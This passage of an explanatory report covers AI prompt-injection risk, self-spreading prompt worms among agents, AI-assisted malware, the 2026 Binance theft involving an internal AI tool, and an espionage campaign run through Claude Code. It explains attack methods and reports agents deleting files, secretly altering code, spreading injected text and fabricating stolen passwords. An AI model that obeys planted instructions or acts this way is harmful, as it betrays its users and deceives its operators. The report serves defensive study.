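The assumption about hostile items matters most. If they were as rare as the affected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' search, about 8 per million, the company would expect around 59 hijacks a year instead. Most of those pages were not trying to harm anyone, so the number of serious hijacks would be lower still. But an attacker can send email to a chosen company, whereas a web page affects only those who visit it. The risk for a particular business therefore depends more on who wants to attack it than on how common such pages are across the web. The harm would also be uneven, which the average doesn't show. If one attacker sends the same message to 10,000 employees who use the same assistant, it may fail nearly everywhere or succeed in hundreds of inboxes in one morning.

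An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not fully independent. The table compares published results for Claude models with the results expected from the rate for one attempt if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier.

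| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

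The real figures are lower, probably because attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and never on others. Persistence still raised the success rate against Opus 5 tenfold over 15 attempts, and the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt against Opus 4.6 with its safeguards on. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could see the agent's conversation, so their rates are an upper limit for one attempt. A real attacker who has only a stranger's email address knows much less, but may have thousands of addresses.

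### What a hijacked assistant can do

The calculation estimates the number of hijacks, but the losses also depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. As Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani put it, "The impact scales with AI privilege." If each of the company's 7,300 hijacks triggered a payment of $5,000, the sum in the web page that Forcepoint found, the company would lose $36.5 million a year. A model ten times harder to hijack would reduce that loss to $3.65 million. Using an assistant that couldn't make payments would eliminate it, even with the more easily fooled model, though the hijacks could still do other damage.

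Willison's three conditions for data theft suggest three ways to prevent it. Developers can deny an assistant access to private data, keep it from reading outside text that may contain injected instructions, or block the ways it can send data out. An email assistant that cannot read outside email is not much use, and one that cannot see the calendar or files is little better, so blocking the ways out often sacrifices the least usefulness. EchoLeak shows how hard it is to find them all. Designs such as CaMeL try to build such limits into the system by keeping outside text from choosing an agent's actions.

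An agent following hidden instructions can do harm without sending anything to the attacker. It can delete files, mark the deadline email as read or stop recording an intruder's traffic, and if it can write to other agents, it may pass the instructions on.

Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. That helps only if the person sees more than the assistant's summary. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action to its summary, asking the employee to change where a supplier's payments go. An employee who relied on that summary to approve the change would send the money to the attacker, so the approval screen has to show the original invoice and the account details already on file.

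## Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another

EchoLeak needed a separate email for each victim. If the email had also made Copilot copy the hidden instructions into outgoing messages, the attack could have spread to the victim's colleagues, much as a worm does. Researchers have built several attacks of this kind since 2024. These attacks spread as text that the AI applications themselves copy, whereas ordinary malware that calls an AI model for help is a program that breaks into computers, as the 1988 worm did, and uses the model to work out how.

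### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, gave the first demonstration of instructions that spread between AI agents. They named their worm Morris II because Cornell students had written both it and the original Morris worm. They attacked email assistants they had written themselves, not a commercial product. The assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Pro to answer messages automatically, and the researchers tested them on 50 real emails from one researcher's account.

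Like Copilot, the assistants stored past emails and retrieved relevant ones when drafting a reply. The attacker's email contained a jailbreak and instructions to repeat the whole text in the reply, along with any email addresses and phone numbers the model could see. It spread in three steps:

1. The first user's assistant stores the attacker's email.
2. Someone else writes to that user, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background for its answer.
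3. The reply carries the instructions and the private details to the new person, whose assistant stores them in turn.

The attacker didn't receive the stolen details, because the email software determined where replies went. The aim would be to embarrass people by exposing their data to others.

How fast the worm spread depended on how many stored emails the assistant gave the model for each reply. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini copied the instructions and leaked data whenever the attacker's email was among them, but the search retrieved that email only 5–10% of the time, so the worm spread once in every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30 stored emails, it spread once in every two to five emails received, although Gemini copied it only 40–80% of the time. With more than 30, copying mostly failed.

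The team also built a worm carried by an image. They altered the image in an advertising email by applying, in repeated small steps, the method Goodfellow and colleagues had devised for fooling image classifiers. The open model LLaVA labelled the email as spam when it contained the original image, but as something to forward when it contained the altered one, and the software then sent it on.

In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, with 100 emails each. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was given 20 emails at a time, about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts it wrote leaked data and contained a complete copy of the worm. The team then simulated chains of 20 employees. The model kept copying the worm and leaking data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee, but the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. This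 second test assumed that every assistant retrieved the malicious email, so it measured only how reliably the text was copied from one assistant to the next. Cohen (2025) reports for the conference version that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

The experiment shows that such a worm is feasible, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that nobody observed it on public email systems. The worm was also easy to notice, since anyone who read a draft before sending it would have seen a block of strange instructions and a list of other people's contact details.

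### Agents that can edit their own instructions

The assistants in Morris II could only write emails. Many newer agents also keep files between sessions, and some can rewrite the files that tell them how to behave. OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations, loads these instruction files into its system prompt every time it starts. If an attacker's text gets into the files, it has the same authority as the owner's instructions.

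In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested self-spreading instructions on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. The attack began with a single message in a shared channel. An infected agent saved the attacker's text in its start-up file, carried out a harmful task at each restart and passed the text to other agents it met. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. Tampered add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%. The text spread through chains of up to five agents, weakening mainly because models reworded it. An adapted version infected Hermes Agent, an independently written program, at similar rates.

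Researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL connected AI agents in pairs and erased their conversations after each meeting, so a text could survive only if an agent wrote it to a file (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, *Mind Viruses*, 2026). They had a language model write many variants of each text, keep those that spread best and improve them further, which gave the attacker a considerable advantage. The resulting texts spread steadily from agent to agent and made the agents advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly alter code, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script. A text meant to steal secrets never spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

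Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on, deleted them from its own start-up file and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku, so here too a more capable model was not necessarily safer.

OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own models. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red, OpenAI looked for injections that make an agent repeat them where others will read them. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), one email made an agent reply in Spanish and include the whole message, so that an agent answering the reply would read the same instructions. Another injection made the model delete the user's report and copy the attack into a file. A third led GPT-5.5 through a series of messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, until it forwarded the attack to colleagues.

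Other researchers have extended the idea to new channels. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration in which instructions spread among coding assistants through shared code repositories, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies worms that cross from one agent platform to another.

### The condition for spread

A worm grows if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other. For text that agents pass on, this means

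contacts reached × chance an agent obeys × chance it forwards > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that an infected agent can reach 20 others, each has a 10% chance of obeying the text, and any that obeys has an 80% chance of passing it on.

20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6

Each round of infections is then 1.6 times as large as the last, and the tenth round contains about 110 agents. If better training cuts the chance of obeying to 4%, the result is

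20 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.64

The worm now dies out after infecting fewer than three agents on average, including the first. A worm that each infected agent passes to more than one other on average can still die out early by chance, and any worm slows down once most of an agent's contacts already have it.

Only contacts whose agents read the message count. If just five of the 20 people use a vulnerable assistant, 1.6 falls to 0.4. Repeated messages raise the figure. If an agent writes to each contact ten times before anyone notices, and each message has an independent 4% chance of being obeyed, the chance that a contact's agent obeys at least once is about 34%, and 0.64 rises to more than 5.

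Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded why transmission failed, which gives rough measurements of two of the three factors. When an infected agent saved the text in its start-up file, it brought the text up in 77% of meetings, and the other agent then accepted it about 71% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an infection rate of 55%, so the text needs only two contacts per infected agent to spread. When the agent saved the text in an ordinary file, it usually ignored or forgot it and brought it up in only about 32% of meetings. The infection rate was 17%, so the text needs six contacts per infected agent.

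The table shows how safeguards change the illustrative figure of 1.6.

| Factor | Safeguards that lower it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts reached | Restrict whom an agent may write to; shut down infected agents quickly | 20 to 10 contacts: 0.8 |
| Chance an agent obeys | Train the model against injections; warn it in the system prompt | 10% to 4%: 0.64 |
| Chance it forwards | Make start-up files read-only; block outgoing text that repeats incoming text; have a person check messages | 80% to 32%: 0.64 |

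Training has made agents less likely to obey injected instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 4% in the example. At that rate, and with 80% forwarding, a worm would still spread among agents with 33 or more contacts each, which a company-wide assistant could easily have. OpenAI now includes self-copying injections in the training of future models.

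A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked even better in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It made agents almost completely resistant, even when the team tried to develop texts to get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the self-spreading text. But the warning described exactly what the team was testing, and Nguyen and colleagues found that warnings reduced ordinary injections without stopping them, so relying on such a warning alone is probably unwise.

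Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares what a model reads with what it writes, which makes the model less likely to forward a worm. The filter caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal messages. At that rate, an organisation that sends 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have to release 150 of them by hand, which is tedious but manageable.

OpenClaw has a setting that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues found that it stopped their worm completely, but none of the public installations they examined had it switched on.

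### Malware that uses a model to break in

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads by breaking into machines and doesn't need an AI agent on them to follow its instructions. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge gave it a small language model with public weights. The worm examines each machine, has the model plan an attack and tries another approach if that fails. The model runs on infected computers with suitable graphics chips, which also process requests from weaker infected devices, so an AI company can't stop the worm by closing an account.

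The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines with known security flaws and bad settings. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Only 44% of individual attempts worked, but the many copies could keep trying. The worm also read security advisories to exploit three flaws made public after the model was trained.

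The researchers had filled the network with weaknesses, which made it a favourable target. Trevor Horwitz, TrustNet's security chief, argues in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real company networks are messier and harder for a worm to spread through. He expects attackers to use AI first for individual steps of an attack, such as choosing a flaw or writing a phishing email.

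### Comparison with a conventional worm

| | Conventional worm | Text that agents pass on | Malware that uses a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it copies | Program code | Ordinary language, sometimes with a link or file | Program code and, on some machines, a model |
| What it runs on | Machines with particular flaws | Any agent whose model follows the text, whatever the computer | Machines with any of many known flaws |
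| Whether it varies | Only as far as its author planned | Models often reword it | It plans a new attack for each machine and can edit its own code |
| How defenders detect it | Known code and unusual traffic | Outgoing text that repeats incoming text; changed start-up files | Break-in attempts and unexpected use of graphics chips |
| Whether a patch ends it | Yes, for the flaws it uses, on machines that install it | Not by itself, because agents are meant to follow instructions in text | Only if defenders close every weakness it can use |

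When agents reword a text worm as they pass it on, it may get past a filter that looks for exact copies, but it may also stop serving the attacker's purpose. In one chain run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a text about American dominance turned into advice about the computers the agents ran on. It kept spreading just as well but no longer carried its original message. The most successful texts avoided this by including an instruction to copy them exactly, but exact copies are the easiest to detect.

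The security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. When someone used the document as a source for Microsoft's Copilot, it copied the instructions into the new file, which could then infect others. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026 and tried twice to fix it without success. Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the hidden text. The attack is closer to a virus than a worm, because it travels inside files and spreads only when someone reuses them.

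### Spread outside the laboratory

There is little sign of text worms in ordinary use so far. OpenAI found none in real security incidents or anywhere outside its training environments. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread them on Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents interacted at its peak, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Their experiments suggest some reasons. They built a local imitation of Moltbook and could not develop ordinary text that spread on it. Agents trusted social media posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions. The only version that worked moderately well, on Gemini 3 Flash, used an installation script to overwrite the agent's start-up file, so it was partly a conventional virus.

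Researchers have shown that text can copy itself through current models, unmodified agent software and a commercial Microsoft product. A large outbreak among agents belonging to strangers is still a projection. That projection assumes that agents will have more contacts and more freedom to act, and that safeguards will not improve as quickly.

An outbreak inside one company may be more likely, because agents that work together have reason to trust each other's messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with teams of six agents sharing a coding project, with one agent already infected. A text calling for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their work and wrote scripts to spread the text. The most serious step, a command sent to the cloud service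 hosting them, occurred in 1 of 20 trials. The texts spread much less when the infected agent could write to only one colleague. A company can create the same bottleneck by letting only one agent, with few permissions, read outside messages.

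## The 2026 Binance theft and attacks through company AI tools

A company's AI tools can also help an intruder who is already inside. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. In its first findings, published on 3 November, Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, along with fake job interviews and malicious software. It has not said what the AI tool was, so the tool's role in the theft is hard to judge.

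### From June to October

Binance traces the attack to June, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). An engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program many Mac users use to install other software. The attackers had advertised the copy above the real version in a search engine's results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and his colleagues' names.

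In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different Binance engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. The engineer had a video interview with a supposed HR representative, then a text interview with the "CEO" of a company that did not exist. The attackers won his trust partly by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos. They then asked him to download a programming assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed and that gave the attackers control of the machine.

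On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers, the one from June and another who wrote wallet software. On the first engineer's computer they found an access token, a stored credential that lets a program log in without a password. This token allowed the attackers to launch software on Binance's servers.

Nine days later, they logged in to the wallet software engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first engineer, launched a malicious program on the servers and reached the internal service that authorises transfers by signing them. Binance found no evidence that the secret signing keys had leaked, but the attackers did not need them. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that the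 safety of a key hardly matters once someone controls software that is allowed to sign with it.

The attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They also gave their own program partial control of a Binance wallet, using an Ethereum feature that lets an account authorise a program to act on its behalf. Suspending withdrawals could not cancel that authority because it was recorded on the blockchain, not in Binance's withdrawal system. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) adds that Binance divided control of its keys among several parties, so no single key could revoke the authority either. Dividing control normally helps prevent theft, but here it slowed the response. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

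Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The exchange covered its customers' losses with company money. It could afford this because the theft amounted to about 4.4% of its holdings, according to The Block's *Binance*.

### The attribution to North Korea

On 31 October, the FBI blamed the theft on North Korea, specifically the group TraderTraitor, which it had also blamed for the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had reached the same conclusion within a day of the attack. The FBI also published 628 wallet addresses and asked the industry to block transactions linked to them. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* points out that the FBI named no individuals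 and did not establish exactly how the attackers got in.

Donald Trump cast doubt on the finding the same day, telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea" (Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*). North Korea rejected the accusation, and Kim Jong Un's sister called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The fake interview fits North Korea's record, and Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of them using similar tricks. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since other thieves could copy a well-known method. The agreement between the FBI and the companies that traced the money is stronger evidence, though neither has identified the people involved.

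Some of the evidence may be permanently lost. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance first suspected a single engineer's laptop but had by then found further points of entry, and it still describes its findings as preliminary.

### What the AI tool contributed

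Binance has said that the attackers used the tool to reach two more computers, but it has not said which of the tool's functions they abused. Some press reports go beyond what Binance has disclosed. For example, ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, but the Binance statements it quotes do not use that word.

At least three explanations fit the published facts. The attackers may have used the tool as the deceived engineer could and found that it had access to his colleagues' machines. They may have planted text that the tool, or an assistant on a colleague's computer, followed as instructions, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or they may have exploited an ordinary programming error in the software around the model. The remedies would be narrower permissions in the first case, better separation of instructions from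 data in the second and a patch in the third. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That suggests permissions were at least part of the problem, but a cautious company would probably do the same in any of the three cases.

Only a limited number of Binance engineers have direct access to wallets, and the engineer deceived in September was apparently not one of them. The AI tool was important because it let the attackers get from his computer to two others that were much closer to the wallets. One of the two belonged to the engineer whose machine and credentials Binance had already replaced in June, so the tool also helped the attackers undo that repair.

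The attackers still needed the access token on that engineer's computer and a signing service that accepted their requests. They might also have reached the two computers another way, since intruders moved between machines inside organisations long before AI tools existed, and these attackers had spent months on the attack. The AI tool was part of the successful attack, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether the theft would have failed without it.

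Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's use of AI. The rest of the attack involved a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model".

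*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) gives AI a larger role, blaming "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from plain-language requests. This seems unfair to the engineer in June, who was only trying to install a coding tool. The tampered Homebrew harmed him, and the same trick would have worked with any software that people search for. The AI itself was not at fault, but its use as bait is a real risk when employees are in a hurry to try new tools.

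Landymore also wonders whether the attackers generated the personal photos and videos with AI, but says this is unclear. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is consistent with Segal's statement that the other steps did not require a model, since the attackers could still have used one. AI could save a lot of work for an attacker who approaches many employees, and Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao believes that this campaign targeted hundreds. But there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI for this purpose.

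The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent.

### Salesloft Drift and Amazon Q

Segal also called the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools, but an earlier case makes that doubtful. Drift, an AI chat agent made by the American company Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites. To record those conversations, it needs access to its customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift therefore held an access token for each customer that had connected it to Salesforce.

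Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems, took the tokens, and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The intruder searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other services, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from its account, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

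The attacker targeted the permissions of Drift's agent and did not have to deceive its model. The loss was data, and there is no reliable total for it in money. Any other program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker. AI matters here mainly because an agent is more useful when it can reach more systems, which gives customers a reason to connect it to all of them.

Amazon's case in July 2025 involved the model more directly. Developers had installed the extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, in a popular code editor nearly a million times. An outsider added text to the extension's public source code, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an official release. The text was an instruction for the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon traced the breach to an access token in its automated build system that had broader permissions than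 it needed.

Amazon said that a mistake in the added code kept it from running and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the flaw was deliberate and meant to expose Amazon's poor security. Either way, the safety of a very large number of users depended on an error or a stranger's goodwill. The attacker changed the software around the model, but the plan was for the model to do the damage, with whatever permissions each developer had given it.

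### Permissions that pass to whoever gives the orders

In all three incidents, a tool had wide permissions for good reasons, and someone who had never been granted those permissions was able to use them. Security specialists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a program that translated code for its users and was also allowed to write to the company's billing records. When a user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the records, which the user had no right to change. Hardy called the program a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

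The Amazon plan was a clear example of this. Drift differs slightly, since the thief took the agent's credentials and used them directly. The Binance attack could have been either kind. Binance's signing service was not an AI, but it was certainly a confused deputy, because it used its authority over the wallets on an intruder's instructions.

AI tools make the old problem worse in two ways. Hardy's program could do only a few fixed things, whereas an agent can try almost anything its permissions allow. And because language models can mistake planted text for a command, an attacker may be able to direct an agent without logging in to anything.

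### The repairs

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access tokens on 20 August 2025, and Salesloft later took the product offline while it changed credentials and checked its systems. This cut off the thief's access, but the thief had already copied customer records, so each affected customer also had to replace any passwords and keys in them. Amazon replaced the credentials involved, removed the planted text and released a clean version of the extension, which users had to install.

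Binance rebuilt its wallet system in a new environment, replaced the affected computers and cancelled the stolen credentials, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It also tightened controls on employees' devices and the wallet service, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. It is keeping some measures private so that attackers can't study them, which is reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rebuilt AI tool has fewer permissions than the old one. If the new monitoring uses a language model, an intruder could also plant instructions for it in the logs, as in the case Merveille described.

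Several critics think the more basic failure was letting unknown code run on a work computer. Binance described the malware as "zero-day", a term for flaws that defenders have had no time to fix. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware, and that employees had simply run a malicious program that the security software didn't recognise. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommended controlling what employees can download and run. Segal advised opening such assignments only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports an infection from a job interview, since employees who are secretly job hunting have a strong reason to keep quiet.

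These measures would have made the September infection less likely, but an attacker with hundreds of targets needs only one of them to make a mistake. It therefore also matters what an infected computer can reach. If an AI tool acts only with the permissions of the employee using it, it gives an intruder on that employee's computer little access that the computer didn't already provide. At Binance, that rule would probably have kept the attackers from using the tool to reach two other engineers, unless they used it to plant instructions that those engineers' own software then followed.

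The rule is harder to apply to an agent like Drift, which works when no employee is present and so needs its own credentials. Its customers could still have limited what it could read. A chat agent that records new sales contacts has no obvious need to read years of support requests, which contained many of the passwords.

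## Advanced models used for attacks, and limits on who may use them

The Binance thieves turned a company's AI tool against it. Misuse, which Kurzweil had in mind when he wrote of the wrong hands, requires only an attacker with access to a capable model. In March 2025, the hackers Anthropic caught misusing Claude were mostly copying malware and phishing text from a chat window. By September, one group had Claude carry out the break-ins itself.

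### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

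The attackers built a control program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Once an operator entered a target, copies of Claude looked for weak points in the target's systems, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weak points to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

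Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers misrepresented their purpose. Their persistent activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed their accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each intrusion campaign. That percentage leaves out a lot of human labour. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people built the control program, which was the hardest part. He thinks that without the AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten.

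Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How good is the evidence?

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were.

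Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That is a decent answer to Beaumont, at least for defenders who have such agreements. It does not answer Easterly, because the 80–90% figure still rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. A day after publication, the company also had to correct its description of the peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

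Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and concludes that defenders should use more of it, so it has some interest in a dramatic story. But the story is also unflattering, because the company's safeguards failed for a while and its model fabricated results.

The attribution to China rests on overlaps with the equipment and habits of earlier state-sponsored groups, and on targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six on weekdays and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday, which is weaker evidence because it is easy to fake. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner could watch them, and guessed that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at the job than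 anything they could run privately.

Such cases are no longer rare. Malpedia, a German malware catalogue, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 group labels, though the labels don't indicate how much harm each group did. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

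### How quickly the ability has grown

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In some of its tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system. The models' success rate on the apprentice-level versions of these tests rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

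AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February. The difference is large over a year:

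2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times longer tasks

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer tasks

Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved all six of the tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, and six tasks is a very small sample. But the test clearly had no tasks hard enough to show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability.

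AISI's other tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated company networks in which a model has to chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment.

| Published | Model | Test network | Complete solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
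| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The first two networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

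AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, added protective software and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models received only an objective, and they solved the range by doing original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

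The test conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre wrote that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

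The range of systems that advanced models can attack is changing quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular in September, concluded that the model could threaten real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result with the same model came less than three months later, although the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

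### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The research organisation Epoch AI examined these two abilities separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

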